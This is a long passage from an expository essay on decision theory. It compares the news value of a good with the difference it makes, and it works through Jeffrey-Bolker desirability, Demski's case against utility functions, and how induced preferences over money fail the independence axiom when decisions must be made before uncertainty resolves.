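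The commenter replied that a person who learned they would be a whale for a day should conclude that they probably live in a universe with magic. The expected utility of such a universe depends far more on what magic will do for the rest of time than on that one day. Comparing the whale day with a day that includes some ordinary pleasure would then make little sense.

Suppose that ordinary worlds are worth 10 and magic worlds 1,000, and that someone thinks the chance of living in a magic world is one in a million. A whale day adds 1 and occurs only in magic worlds. This person's expected utility is about 10.001, and it rises to 1,001 if they learn that they will have a whale day. The news is worth about 991, of which 990 comes from the existence of magic and 1 from the day itself.

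Confusing the two numbers would give the wrong answer in the post's running example, where a whale day is 500 sandwiches better than a normal day. If the whale day adds 1, a sandwich adds 0.002, and the news of a whale day is worth nearly half a million sandwiches.

nyan_sandwich conceded the point and patched the example. We have to imagine believing that wizards turn people into whales often enough that it wouldn't overturn our picture of reality, but rarely enough that it would still be a treat. A normal day in a magic world goes with a utility of 1,000 and a whale day with 1,001, so the difference is 1 again. The gamble also works, because a wizard who offers a 1/500 chance of a whale day has already revealed that magic exists, whether or not the person accepts.

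The patch works only if you learn nothing else important from the news of a whale day. If only kind wizards turn people into whales, and they also improve the world in other ways, the news of a whale day will again be worth more than the day itself.

### The value of news and the difference a good makes

The two numbers differ in how they weight the possible backgrounds. For a good G and backgrounds b, they are

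News: Σ_b P(b | G)·U(G, b) − Σ_b P(b | no G)·U(no G, b)

Difference made: Σ_b P(b)·[U(G, b) − U(no G, b)]

The second is the expected marginal value from the lunchtime example, which uses the same probabilities with and without the good. The two agree whenever having the good is independent of the background. Otherwise, they can have opposite signs. Suppose someone values a healthy day at 10, a day of illness without medicine at 3, and a day of illness with medicine at 5. If they take medicine exactly when they are ill, learning that they will take it tomorrow is bad news, worth 5 less than learning that they won't. But the medicine makes each day of illness better by 2.

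Decision theorists disagree about which number should guide a choice. Evidential decision theorists choose the act with the highest expected utility given that they perform it, that is, the act that would be the best news. Causal decision theorists consider only what the act would cause. Both would take the medicine, because a person who already feels ill learns nothing more about their health by taking it.

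The theories give different advice in an example that Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, takes from the philosopher David Lewis. You and your twin each choose to act nicely or nastily, without any influence on each other, and you care only about your own benefit:

| | Twin is nice | Twin is nasty |
|---|---|---|
| You are nice | 5 | 0 |
| You are nasty | 7 | 1 |

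You and your twin think so much alike that you will probably do the same thing. If the chance of this is 90% whichever way you act, the conditional expected utility of being nice is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, and that of being nasty is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7, or 1.6. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends being nice. But whatever your twin does, you gain 1 or 2 by being nasty, so causal decision theory recommends being nasty.

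According to Broome, most people who have considered such cases side with the causal theory about what to do. A government deciding whether to expand the money supply faces a problem of the same form when the public has probably predicted its decision. Expanding is better whatever the public expects, but a decision to expand is evidence that the public expected it, and then expanding only causes inflation. Broome's own view is that the evidential theory's number, the conditional expectation, measures how good something would be, which need not settle what to do. It would be better for you, in a natural sense, if you acted nicely, and you would have reason to be pleased if you learned that you were going to.

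For most limited goods, the disagreement has no practical effect. Choosing a sandwich from a menu gives almost no evidence about one's existing health or other facts the choice doesn't affect. The sandwich's value as news, compared with the news of going without, is therefore close to the value of the difference it causes.

### Jeffrey's desirability

nyan_sandwich's answer to the commenter still started from complete world histories and averaged over them. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory of utility for propositions doesn't have to start there. A proposition such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends" has a utility of its own, which Jeffrey called its desirability. If A and B are incompatible, meaning that they can't both be true, then

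Des(A or B) = [P(A)·Des(A) + P(B)·Des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

This is the average that made it possible to merge fine outcomes into coarse ones, but it now applies at every level of detail.

Savage used the swim as an example of a consequence, but Broome points out that it is an uncertain prospect, because the swimmer may get cramp and may then drown. Suppose that swimming without cramp is worth 10, having cramp but surviving is worth 0, and drowning is worth −1,000. If 1% of swimmers with cramp drown, a swim with cramp is worth −10. If the chance of cramp is 5%, the swim is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10, or 9.

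If we asked what else might happen to someone who swims without cramp, the 10 would turn out to be an average too. Savage's theory distinguishes the utility of a final outcome from the expected utility of an uncertain act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy emphasises that Jeffrey's theory does not, since each thing we average over may be another uncertain prospect. In Jeffrey's theory, acts are also propositions, and they differ from the rest only in that the agent can make them true.

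A convenient scale gives a desirability of 0 to any proposition that is certain to be true, such as "either I swim or I don't", so that good news has a positive desirability and bad news a negative one. The desirability of a good then depends on how much the person already expects it. If getting a sandwich is 5 better than not getting one, and the person is 90% sure of getting it, the sandwich has a desirability of 0.5 and its absence −4.5. At 10%, the numbers are 4.5 and −0.5. The gap is 5 in both cases, so to find what a sandwich is worth, we should compare it with its absence and not with what the person already expects.

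### An algebra with no complete worlds

The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the theory's axioms in the 1960s. They concern an agent's preferences over a set of propositions. The set contains the negation of each of its propositions and the disjunction ("or") of any two, but leaves out the contradiction, which nobody can rank. It is also atomless, which means that for every proposition in the set, the set also contains a more specific one that could still be true. We can refine "I swim" to "I swim and get cramp", then add the temperature of the water, and so on without end. A complete world state would be a proposition that nobody could refine, so the set contains none.

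The values nevertheless fit together. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever, and heads on the first toss is worth 1/2, heads on the second 1/4, heads on the third 1/8, and so on. "The first toss lands heads" has a desirability of 3/4. If the second toss also lands heads, this rises to 7/8, and if it lands tails, it falls to 5/8. The average of 7/8 and 5/8 is 3/4, as the formula requires. We can divide each of these cases by the third toss, then the fourth, and so on, without ever reaching a proposition that describes the whole sequence.

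We could have calculated these values from the endless sequences, since each has a definite total. But each sequence has a probability of zero, so changing the total for one of them wouldn't change any desirability. Bolker's axioms don't require the agent to have preferences between such sequences. His theorem says that if an agent's preferences over the propositions satisfy the axioms, we can assign the propositions probabilities and desirabilities that obey the averaging formula and match the agent's ranking.

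Besides completeness, transitivity and a form of continuity, the theorem needs two axioms. The first, averaging, is that if A and B are incompatible, "A or B" ranks between them, or equal to both if they are equally good. The second, impartiality, concerns a test of whether two equally good propositions, A and B, are equally probable. The test is whether "A or C" is as good as "B or C", where C is a third proposition. Suppose A and B are both worth 4, and C is worth 0 and has a probability of 0.2. If A also has a probability of 0.2, "A or C" is worth 2. If B has a probability of 0.6, "B or C" is worth 3. An agent who prefers "B or C" therefore thinks B more likely than A. Impartiality requires the test to give the same answer whichever third proposition we use, provided it is incompatible with A and B and not equally good. Broome admits that this explanation presupposes the averaging formula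 that the axiom is supposed to help prove, but he finds the same fault in one of Savage's postulates.

Atomlessness is a strong assumption, but an agent can satisfy it by imagining coin tosses. Anything that might happen could happen with the next toss landing heads or tails, and the agent can always imagine another toss. Broome also considers the opposing view that complete possible worlds are plausible candidates for final outcomes, whose value would not depend on the agent's beliefs. He doesn't claim to refute this view, but he argues that it is safer not to rely on a theory that assumes final outcomes exist, because people's actual preferences, even about a swim, always depend partly on what they think will follow.

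### Preferences without lotteries

A VNM agent must rank every lottery over its outcomes, whatever the probabilities. If the outcomes are tomorrow's weather, one lottery gives fine weather if a coin lands heads and rain if it lands tails. No coin has this effect, so the agent has to imagine a world with different causal laws. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent can keep its actual beliefs about what causes what, which he considered the theory's main advantage. Instead of using lotteries, the theory joins propositions with "or", and they keep the probabilities the agent already gives them.

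Complete outcomes make the problem with lotteries worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem in Savage's theory with someone deciding whether to buy lemonade or cocoa for the weekend. Lemonade is better in hot weather, so the outcomes have to mention the weather. But Savage's theory requires preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states, including an act that results in "I drink lemonade in hot weather" if the weather is cold. The more detailed the outcomes, the more of these acts are nonsensical. If each outcome is a complete world state, it fits only one state of the world, and almost every act is impossible. Similarly, a complete history in which nobody ever holds a lottery cannot be a lottery prize.

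Jeffrey's theory also doesn't need states whose probabilities are independent of the agent's acts. A smoker who is thinking of quitting would naturally consider how long they might live, but quitting changes the probability of a long life. Savage's theory therefore requires different states, such as the ways the smoker's body might respond to tobacco. In Jeffrey's theory, the smoker can use the probability of a long life given that they quit. Using conditional probabilities this way is convenient when the act affects the probabilities, but it leads to the disputed advice in the twin example.

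Jeffrey's averaging condition is much weaker than the VNM independence axiom, which applies to mixtures with any probabilities, so an agent with his kind of preferences need not satisfy independence. But such an agent still can't have the Allais preferences if they accept the stated chances and give each prize the same desirability wherever it appears, because they value each option at a probability-weighted average.

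One drawback of doing without lotteries is that some outcomes can't be assigned a desirability. The averaging axiom excludes propositions with a probability of zero. If B had a probability of zero and were worse than A, "A or B" would be exactly as good as A, although the axiom requires it to be worse. A person who is certain that magic is impossible therefore can't give a whale day any desirability, whereas a VNM agent can include it as a prize in an imaginary lottery.

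### Looser numbers

The other price is that preferences no longer determine the numbers as tightly. VNM preferences leave only the zero and the unit open. In Jeffrey's theory, even with certainty fixed at 0, we can choose a constant c and replace the probability and desirability of every proposition with

P′(A) = P(A)·[1 + c·Des(A)]

Des′(A) = Des(A) / [1 + c·Des(A)]

as long as 1 + c·Des(A) is positive for every proposition. (We can also multiply all the desirabilities by a positive number, as usual.) Here is an example with c = 1/4:

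| Tomorrow is | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/4 | 2 | 3/8 | 4/3 |
| Ordinary | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Bad | 1/4 | −2 | 1/8 | −4 |
| Good or ordinary | 3/4 | 2/3 | 7/8 | 4/7 |
| Ordinary or bad | 3/4 | −2/3 | 5/8 | −4/5 |
| Good or bad | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

Both sets of numbers obey the averaging formula and rank the six propositions in the same order. This also holds for any finer propositions, provided none has an original desirability of −4 or less. But a good day is as likely as a bad day on the old numbers and three times as likely as a bad day on the new ones.

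The new numbers change how limited outcomes compare. An ordinary day is halfway between a bad day and a good one on the old numbers, but three quarters of the way up on the new ones. The figure of 500 sandwiches for a whale day was a proportion of this kind, and in Jeffrey's theory, preferences alone may not determine any such figure. The uncertainty about dollars and yen was less serious because it affected beliefs but not the comparison between the two prizes.

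A VNM lottery would distinguish the two sets of numbers because its probabilities are given. If we offered an exactly even chance of a good or a bad day in place of an ordinary one, an agent with the old numbers would be indifferent and one with the new numbers would refuse. Knowing the agent's probabilities would also distinguish them, because c would then have to be 0, and the proportions would be as definite as in the VNM theory.

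The proportions are also fixed if desirability is unbounded both above and below. Any positive c would then give a bad enough proposition a negative probability, and any negative c would do the same to a good enough proposition, so c must be 0. Theories that let an agent attach any probability to any prize have trouble with unbounded utility. If there are prizes worth 2, 4, 8 and so on, a gamble can offer them with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each prize adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. This is the St. Petersburg paradox, and Jeffrey's theory avoids it because nobody can choose the probabilities. But it's unclear which preferences are unbounded in the required sense. Broome notes that having no best and no worst proposition isn't enough, and he finds Jeffrey's own condition hard to interpret.

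### Demski's case against utility functions

The researcher Abram Demski brought Jeffrey's theory to LessWrong. His *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) argues against a position he calls reductive utility. On this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, preferences are a function from worlds to numbers, and a computer could calculate that function to any desired accuracy. An agent who cares about beauty would then need a utility function that can detect beauty in a list of particle positions.

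Demski proposes starting from what the agent can think about, which makes tables and chairs as legitimate as quarks. The agent assigns values directly to events, which are propositions in Jeffrey's sense. The values of an event and its parts have to agree with the averaging formula, but the agent doesn't have to derive one from the other. Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function, even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

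In his main example, the utility is 10 if somebody ever presses a button and −10 if nobody does, with no penalty for delay. If a world is an endless record of days, no program can calculate the utility of the world in which nobody presses the button, because it would have to check infinitely many days to rule out a later press.

An agent that values events doesn't need this calculation. In Demski's example, the probability that it presses the button is 1/4 on day 1, 1/8 on day 2, 1/16 on day 3 and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never. After n days without a press, the probability that it ever will is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ). Its expected utility is therefore 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day, −6 after two and nearly −10 after ten. Pressing the button immediately is worth 10, so the agent does so without ever having to evaluate an endless record.

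Demski admits that this example is easy because the agent gains nothing by waiting. For harder cases he prefers logical induction, a framework in which a reasoner with limited computing power keeps its expectations coherent enough to be hard to exploit. If waiting had some benefit, even an agent of this kind might delay forever while coherently believing that it would eventually press the button.

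Under the post, a critical reviewer agrees that preferences shouldn't have to refer to microscopic physics. But the reviewer thinks Jeffrey's theory offers only a hint of a solution, because it doesn't specify the language of the propositions or how an agent should revise the propositions' desirabilities after an observation. The reviewer also doubts that we need a new framework, and mentions an alternative called infra-Bayesian physicalism, which keeps utility functions but changes how the agent takes expectations.

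The reviewer also objects that an event's expected utility can be uncomputable. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random and presses the button on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. Running the program for n steps shows whether the button is pressed on day n. But the chance that a random program ever stops is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy. The expected utility here is as uncomputable as the utility function, so moving from worlds to events doesn't help. Demski's calculation worked because he chose convenient probabilities.

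Commenters also questioned whether the argument is about utility functions. One suggested a trivially computable utility function with only two outcomes, "someone presses the button" (10) and "nobody ever does" (−10). Demski replied that two outcomes are too few to represent what the agent sees, because it observes single days. But in Savage's theory, the states an agent has beliefs about can be much more detailed than the outcomes it values. The agent then needs only a probability for "someone presses the button", which it also needs in Jeffrey's theory. The example therefore counts against requiring complete worlds as outcomes, but not against VNM utility for limited ones.

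Demski later acknowledged that he had set up a false dichotomy for illustration and combined three points: that beliefs can be about events, that utilities can be about events, and that uncomputable preferences then look less strange. The random-program example weakens only the third. The first two, which he credits largely to Jeffrey, are enough to let someone give a sandwich a utility without evaluating a complete world.

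But "I have a sandwich" covers many situations, some wonderful and some terrible, and an agent can rank it against "I have no sandwich" only by using its current probabilities for those situations. Another commenter thought it unreasonable to build a single set of probabilities into the theory, because people often change their probabilities by thinking further, without observing anything new.

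## What happens when beliefs change?

nyan_sandwich conceded that new information causes trouble for expected marginal values. How bad this is depends on what the agent has to do before the information arrives. An agent that can wait and then choose only needs to recalculate. But if it has to make some other decision first, it may have no utility function for money at all.

### Hearing a rumour before choosing

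The person in the earlier example doesn't know whether the wizard charges $1 or $2 for immortality. If q, their probability for the lower price, is only 0.05, a dollar is worth 0.05 to them and a 10% chance of $2 is worth 0.1, so they prefer the gamble.

Now suppose that they may hear a rumour that the wizard is cheap. They have a 0.5 chance of hearing it if the price is $1 and a 0.05 chance if the price is $2. The overall chance of hearing it is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0725. By Bayes' rule, their new probability for the lower price is

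0.05 × 0.5 / 0.0725 ≈ 0.345 if they hear the rumour

0.05 × 0.5 / 0.9275 ≈ 0.027 if they don't

| | Probability | Value of $1 | Value of a 10% chance of $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| After hearing the rumour | 0.0725 | 0.345 | 0.1 |
| After hearing nothing | 0.9275 | 0.027 | 0.1 |

The rumour makes the dollar the better choice. The person's tastes haven't changed, but the derived value of a dollar is now almost seven times as high as before.

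A dollar's value to the person today is the average of its possible values later, weighted by their probabilities: 0.0725 × 0.345 + 0.9275 × 0.027 ≈ 0.05. This is because the chance that a dollar buys immortality is the chance that it does and the person hears the rumour, plus the chance that it does and they hear nothing. The averaging works for any fixed prize, provided that the person revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Someone who expects a dollar to be worth more to them tomorrow, on average, should therefore already value it more today.

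However, a stored table of values goes out of date. If the person wrote down 0.05 for $1 and 1 for $2 last week and still uses these numbers after hearing the rumour, they will give up a 34.5% chance of immortality for a 10% chance. They should store the utility of each amount of money at each price, along with their current beliefs about the price, and work out the value of a dollar when they need it.

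The averaging also requires a fixed scale. Suppose the price may be $1, $2 or $3, all equally likely. A dollar is worth 1/3 and $2 is worth 2/3, so the person is indifferent between a sure dollar and a 50% chance of $2. Tomorrow they will learn whether the price is $1. If it is, both amounts buy immortality and the dollar is worth as much as $2. If it isn't, the dollar is worthless, but $2 still has an even chance of being enough. The ratio of the dollar's value to that of $2 will therefore be 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise, which averages to 1/3, while today's ratio is 1/2. So if the scale is reset each day to make $2 worth 1, the dollar's value today won't equal the average of its possible values tomorrow.

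News that endless life is dull would lower even the utility of immortality. The stored outcomes must therefore be detailed enough that their utilities won't change with the news the person expects, but they can leave out anything the person is unlikely to get news about.

The same method works for Jeffrey's desirabilities. If an agent learns that E is true and keeps the old zero and unit, the new desirability of A is the old desirability of "A and E". By the averaging formula, the old desirability of A was an average of the old desirabilities of "A and E" and "A and not E". This update rule partly answers the reviewer of Demski's post, who complained that the theory lacked one.

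A choice that a person can postpone is worth more than any of the fixed prizes in it. Suppose they can wait for the rumour before choosing between the dollar, worth 0.05 today, and the gamble, worth 0.1. They will take the dollar if they hear the rumour and the gamble otherwise, so the postponed choice is worth 0.0725 × 0.345 + 0.9275 × 0.1, or about 0.118. To value it, they need to know what they might learn before choosing, as well as what they believe now.

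### Acting before the result is known

Often people can't wait. Suppose an employee has to sign a lease this week, for a large flat or a small one, and will find out next month whether they get no bonus, a middling payment or a full bonus. Their utilities are:

| | No bonus | Middling payment | Full bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large flat | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Small flat | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The employer offers two pay schemes. The first gives a 60% chance of the full bonus and otherwise nothing. The large flat is then worth 6 and the small one 5.2, so the employee signs for the large flat. The second scheme guarantees the middling payment, which makes the small flat worth 6 and the large one 4, so the employee signs for the small flat. Both schemes are worth 6, so the employee is indifferent between them.

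The employer offers to choose between the schemes by tossing a coin after the employee has signed. This gives a 30% chance of the full bonus, a 50% chance of the middling payment and a 20% chance of nothing. The large flat is then worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 4, or 5, and the small flat is worth 0.3 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.2 × 4, or 5.6. The small flat is the better choice, so the coin toss is worth 5.6, even though each scheme is worth 6.

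No utility function for money can represent these preferences. If one existed, the two schemes would have the same expected utility, and so would an even mixture of them. The employee's preferences over money violate the independence axiom, even though the employee maximises expected utility over money and flats together. The employee's preferences over lotteries on the six combinations in the table satisfy all four axioms.

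The derived utility function v from the wizard example doesn't help, because it requires a background independent of the lottery, and the employee picks the flat to suit the lottery. If they were already tied to one flat, the row for that flat would be a VNM utility for money. Savage's account of limited outcomes also assumes that each one is a single act in the grand world, but "getting the middling payment" means getting it in the small flat under one scheme and might mean getting it in the large flat under another.

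A mixture of this kind can never be worth more than the average of its parts, because with the coin toss the employee has to choose one flat for both schemes instead of the best flat for each.

In *Choice Under Uncertainty*, the economist Mark Machina describes the usual argument for the independence axiom. Suppose you prefer one prospect to another. A coin will give you some third prospect if it lands tails, and whichever of the first two you chose in advance if it lands heads. Your choice matters only if the coin lands heads, and then you are in effect back to the original choice, so you should choose as you would have without the coin. The example of the flat shows what this argument leaves out.

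To see where this fails, suppose the chance of the full bonus rises to 61%. The first scheme is now worth 6.1, so the employee prefers it to the sure payment. Now suppose that a coin is tossed, that tails gives them the middling payment, and that they must say in advance what they want for heads. If they ask for the 61% chance, the best they can do is sign for the small flat, which is worth 5.61. If they ask for the middling payment, they are sure to get it and the small flat is worth 6, so they should ask for the middling payment. When the coin lands heads, they have already signed for the small flat, where the 61% chance is worth only 5.22, so they don't face the original choice again.

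### Induced preferences

Economists call preferences over money "induced" when they come from preferences over what people will do with it. *A Note on Uncertainty and Preferences in a Temporal Context* (Mossin, 1969) and *The Effect of the Timing of Consumption Decisions* (Spence and Zeckhauser, 1972) were among the first papers on how such preferences depend on when people learn their income. *The Cost of Delayed Lottery Resolution* (Bordley, 1988) summarises the earlier finding that if people have to make consumption decisions while they wait for a lottery's result, the lottery's utility will not equal its expected utility.

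In *Temporal von Neumann-Morgenstern and Induced Preferences*, Kreps and Porteus (1979) found that induced preferences typically have no expected utility representation. They separated two effects: people prefer to learn results early because this helps them plan, and the independence axiom can fail among lotteries whose results all arrive on the same date.

The first effect can occur without the second. Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, give the example of a student who is waiting for a place at one of two schools and has to decide where to live. Suppose the utilities are:

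| | School A | School B |
|---|---|---|
| House near A | 5 | 7 |
| House near B | 2 | 10 |

If the student has an even chance of each school and has to choose a house first, both houses are worth 6. If they learn the result first, they can live near the school they will attend, and the average is 7.5. But they prefer school B wherever they live, so they always want a better chance of it. Among lotteries that all resolve after the choice of house, their preferences satisfy the VNM axioms.

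The employee's case also involves the second effect. All three pay schemes resolve after the employee signs the lease, and the independence axiom still fails.

Kreps and Porteus also established exactly when induced preferences satisfy the axioms at each date taken separately. Ergin and Sarver's classification of these theories suggests a simple test for people who prefer early resolution: the early decision may change how much is at stake, but not how the person ranks the lotteries. Suppose that the employee's only early decision is whether to take a language course, which costs 4 in effort but doubles what they get from the holiday their bonus will pay for:

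| | No bonus | Middling payment | Full bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Course | −4 | 6 | 16 |

If a lottery's expected utility is a without the course, it is 2a − 4 with the course. The employee will choose the option with the larger value, so a lottery with a higher a is never worse, and is strictly better if its result also comes after the decision. The employee can therefore rank all such lotteries with the utilities 0, 5 and 10.

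This works because money is utility independent of the course. In both rows, the utility of a middling payment is halfway between that of no bonus and that of a full bonus. Money is not utility independent of the flat, because the middling payment is 40% of the way from no bonus to a full bonus in the large flat but as good as the full bonus in the small one. A person can therefore have a utility for money alone, at least for lotteries that resolve on the same date, if money is utility independent of everything they must decide before that date.

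Ergin and Sarver classify Machina's *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences* (1984) as covering the more general case, where an early decision, such as the choice of flat, can also change how a person ranks the lotteries. Here, the value of a lottery is the highest of several expected utilities, one for each decision the person could make beforehand.

These results partly support the objector, because the planning problem comes from describing outcomes as amounts of money. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) point out that early resolution has no planning advantage when the uncertainty is about consumption itself, because by the time a person knows what they will consume, they can no longer change it. Their experiment on attitudes to timing therefore used a tedious task and time to watch YouTube instead of money. People may still care about the timing for psychological reasons. Kubler,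 Selden and Wei (2026) distinguish such a preference from the planning value of learning about one's income early in *Time Consistency Temporal Resolution and Separation*.

An observer who sees only the money may be unable to tell these reasons apart. Ergin and Sarver consider someone who could get a large pay rise in several years. If this person can borrow, learning now that the rise is coming would let them spend more now. If they can neither save nor borrow but still want to know early, they may dislike waiting, or they may have a decision to make that the observer doesn't see. Ergin and Sarver prove that, under their axioms, any preference for learning the result early can be represented as if the person has such a decision to make.

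### Adding the date to the outcome

One way to repair the theory is to treat the same amount of money as a different outcome depending on when the agent learns about it. In *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, Kreps and Porteus (1978) gave axioms for the preferences of agents who care when a lottery resolves. A single VNM utility function over payoffs generally cannot represent these preferences.

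In the language course example, the employee can't use a single table of utilities for every lottery. For lotteries that resolve after the decision about the course, they can value the three amounts at 0, 5 and 10. If the result comes first, they will take the course only when it is worthwhile, so the amounts are worth 0, 6 and 16. An even chance of the full bonus is as good as the middling payment on the first scale, but better on the second, with 8 against 6. The employee therefore needs a separate table for each date and a rule for comparing lotteries across dates.

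Adding the date is not enough for the flat. Here is what a chance of the full bonus, with nothing otherwise, is worth when the result comes before or after the lease:

| Chance of full bonus | Result before signing | Result after signing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 60% | 7.6 | 6 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 9.4 | 9 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

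When the amount is certain, the date makes no difference. "Full bonus, known early" and "full bonus, known late" must therefore have the same utility, and so must the two versions of "no bonus". An average of these utilities can't depend on the date either, so the difference of 1.6 at a 60% chance is impossible.

Pope and Selten (2010), in *Risk in a simple temporal framework for expected utility theory*, use an argument of this form against Kreps and Porteus. They find it natural for the date to matter less as one outcome becomes nearly certain, because there is less to learn. They prove that if the value of a lottery is an average of utilities for pairs of an outcome and a date, this can't be true unless the date never matters.

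The proof is sound for such averages, but it doesn't seem to apply to Kreps and Porteus's theory as Ergin and Sarver formulate it. With the language course, a 50% chance of the full bonus is worth 8 if the result comes early and 6 if it comes late. At 99% the values are 15.84 and 15.8, and at 100% they are equal. When the result comes late, the employee first takes the average, a, and then chooses the larger of a and 2a − 4, so the late values are not averages of fixed numbers for each amount.

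Feelings about a lottery are harder to include. Pope and Selten's example is a $2 ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of $1 million, whose main benefit may be the hope of winning. The buyer may prefer a late draw because it prolongs the hope. We could describe the losing outcome as "no prize, after a month of hoping". But the hope depends on the odds, so the description has to include them. "No prize, after a month of hoping at a million to one" makes no sense as an outcome of a lottery with a 50% chance of winning, yet the VNM axioms require the agent to rank such a lottery. Pope and Selten conclude that analysing all the satisfactions in a particular decision matters more than finding better axioms.

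### Adding the flat to the outcome

A more reliable way to fix the planning problem is to include the early decision in the outcome. The employee then has six utilities, such as 10 for "full bonus in the large flat", and calculates the expected utility of each combination of pay scheme and flat. This calculation gives all the numbers in the example and violates no axiom.

Someone who wanted a utility for money alone has to give up that aim. The employee can't say what a full bonus is worth without saying where they will live, and can't evaluate a pay scheme without also choosing where to live. If they also have to decide now whether to buy a car, the six outcomes become twelve, and a third decision with two options raises the number to twenty-four.

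The list still leaves out most of a complete world state. The employee can leave out any decision they can make after the result, such as which sandwich to buy next month. They can also leave out any decision they would make the same way under every scheme they are considering, because it is then a fixed part of the background. For example, they needn't mention which city they live in if they don't intend to move.

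### Getting the result first

The employee might instead persuade the employer to announce the bonus before the employee signs the lease. They would then choose the small flat if they got no bonus or a middling one, and the large flat if they got the full bonus. No bonus would have a utility of 4, a middling bonus 6 and a full bonus 10, which is a proper VNM utility for money.

How much the employee learns before signing also determines what the employer's coin toss is worth:

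| What the employee knows when signing | Value |
|---|---|
| Only the overall chances | 5.6 |
| Which pay scheme the coin has chosen | 6 |
| The exact payment | 6.8 |

In each row, the overall chances are 30% for the full bonus, 50% for the middling payment and 20% for nothing. A utility for money alone would give all three rows the same value, because that value depends only on the overall chances.

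With this repair, the numbers are valid only if the employee gets the result in time. If they use 4, 6 and 10 when the result comes after they sign the lease, they will overvalue uncertain prospects. An even chance of the full bonus will seem to be worth 7, so they will prefer it to the sure middling payment at 6, although the chance is worth only 5 whichever flat they choose. People cannot arrange to get every result before deciding, because most of them are waiting for several at any time and have to make decisions meanwhile.

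### Changes too small to affect the decision

A person can have a limited form of utility for money even if their preferences violate the independence axiom. Machina (1985), in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations*, studied people who violate the axiom but whose preferences change smoothly with the probabilities. Such a person has no single VNM utility function, but at each lottery they have a local one, which correctly ranks small changes to that lottery.

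For the employee, the local utility function is the row for the flat they would sign for. With a guaranteed middling payment, they would sign for the small flat, so they can use 4, 6 and 6 for any change in the offer too small to make them switch to the large one. With a 60% chance of the full bonus, they would sign for the large flat and can use 0, 4 and 10. Moving one percentage point of probability from no bonus to the full bonus is worth 0.02 with the small flat's numbers and 0.1 with the large flat's. With exactly a 50% chance of the full bonus and otherwise nothing, the two flats are equally good, and there is no local utility function because one more percentage point adds 0.1 while one less subtracts only 0.02.

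Few people would sign a different lease because of a dollar, so small sums usually still have a definite utility. But the early decision may be small too. Suppose the person at the bus stop, who has no money and needs $2 for the fare, has to decide whether to set off on foot. Taking the bus is worth 10, walking now 5, and waiting and then walking 3. If a lottery with a 10% chance of $2 takes place before they have to decide, it is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5, or 5.5. That is better than a sure dollar, which can't buy a ticket and so leaves them with 5 for walking now. If the lottery takes place just before the bus leaves, waiting for it is worth only 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 3, or 3.7, so they should start walking, and the lottery is worth no more to them than the dollar.

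## What does VNM utility say about trade-offs without risk?

Without uncertainty, an agent has no results to wait for, so the problems of timing don't arise. A sure outcome is a lottery that yields that outcome with probability 1, so an agent who satisfies the axioms prefers whichever sure outcome has the higher VNM utility. The objector accepted this but thought that, without probabilities, the theory only ranks options.

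An order can contain quantities, though, if the options are bundles of goods. Suppose that Mia's utility for s sandwiches and m dollars is s × m. With two sandwiches and $12, her utility is 24. Three sandwiches and $8 also give her 24, so she would pay up to $4 for a third sandwich. Her marginal rate of substitution is how much money she would give up for a little more sandwich:

(∂u/∂s) / (∂u/∂m) = m/s

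When she has two sandwiches and $12, the rate is $6 per sandwich, so she values a hundredth of a sandwich at about 6 cents. She won't pay $6 for a whole sandwich because the rate falls as she gains food and spends money.

Applying an increasing function f to the utility u can change both 24s to almost any other number, but f(u) ranks all bundles the same way u does. The exchange rate also stays the same, because both derivatives in the formula are multiplied by f′(u), which cancels. Leo's utility is ln s + ln m, which is the logarithm of Mia's, and Nora's is −1/(s × m). Leo and Nora would also pay up to $4 for the third sandwich, and no choice among sure bundles could distinguish the three of them.

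A gamble can. Each of them may have two sandwiches and $2 for certain, or toss a coin for either one sandwich and $1 or four sandwiches and $4:

| | Utility | Coin toss | Sure bundle | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | s × m | 8.5 | 4 | Coin toss |
| Leo | ln s + ln m | 1.39 | 1.39 | Indifferent |
| Nora | −1/(s × m) | −0.53 | −0.25 | Sure bundle |

Economists call information in a utility function ordinal if every increasing transformation preserves it, and cardinal if only a change of zero and unit does. How many dollars a sandwich is worth to someone is ordinal information, and their attitude to the coin toss is cardinal. The objector is therefore right that only the order of outcomes matters under certainty, but that order is enough to determine the sandwich's worth in dollars. In the comments on *Pinpointing Utility*, nyan_sandwich similarly remarked that something like a scale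 does appear in economics when outcomes have separate parts, but that it comes down to a ranking of whole outcomes.

Gambles can also help with a choice that involves no risk. Suppose someone can't decide between a week's holiday and a new bicycle. They compare each with a gamble between a day as a whale and a normal day, and find that the holiday is as good as a 30% chance of the whale day and the bicycle is as good as a 20% chance. If they satisfy the axioms, they must prefer the holiday.

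### Does a bigger difference mean a stronger preference?

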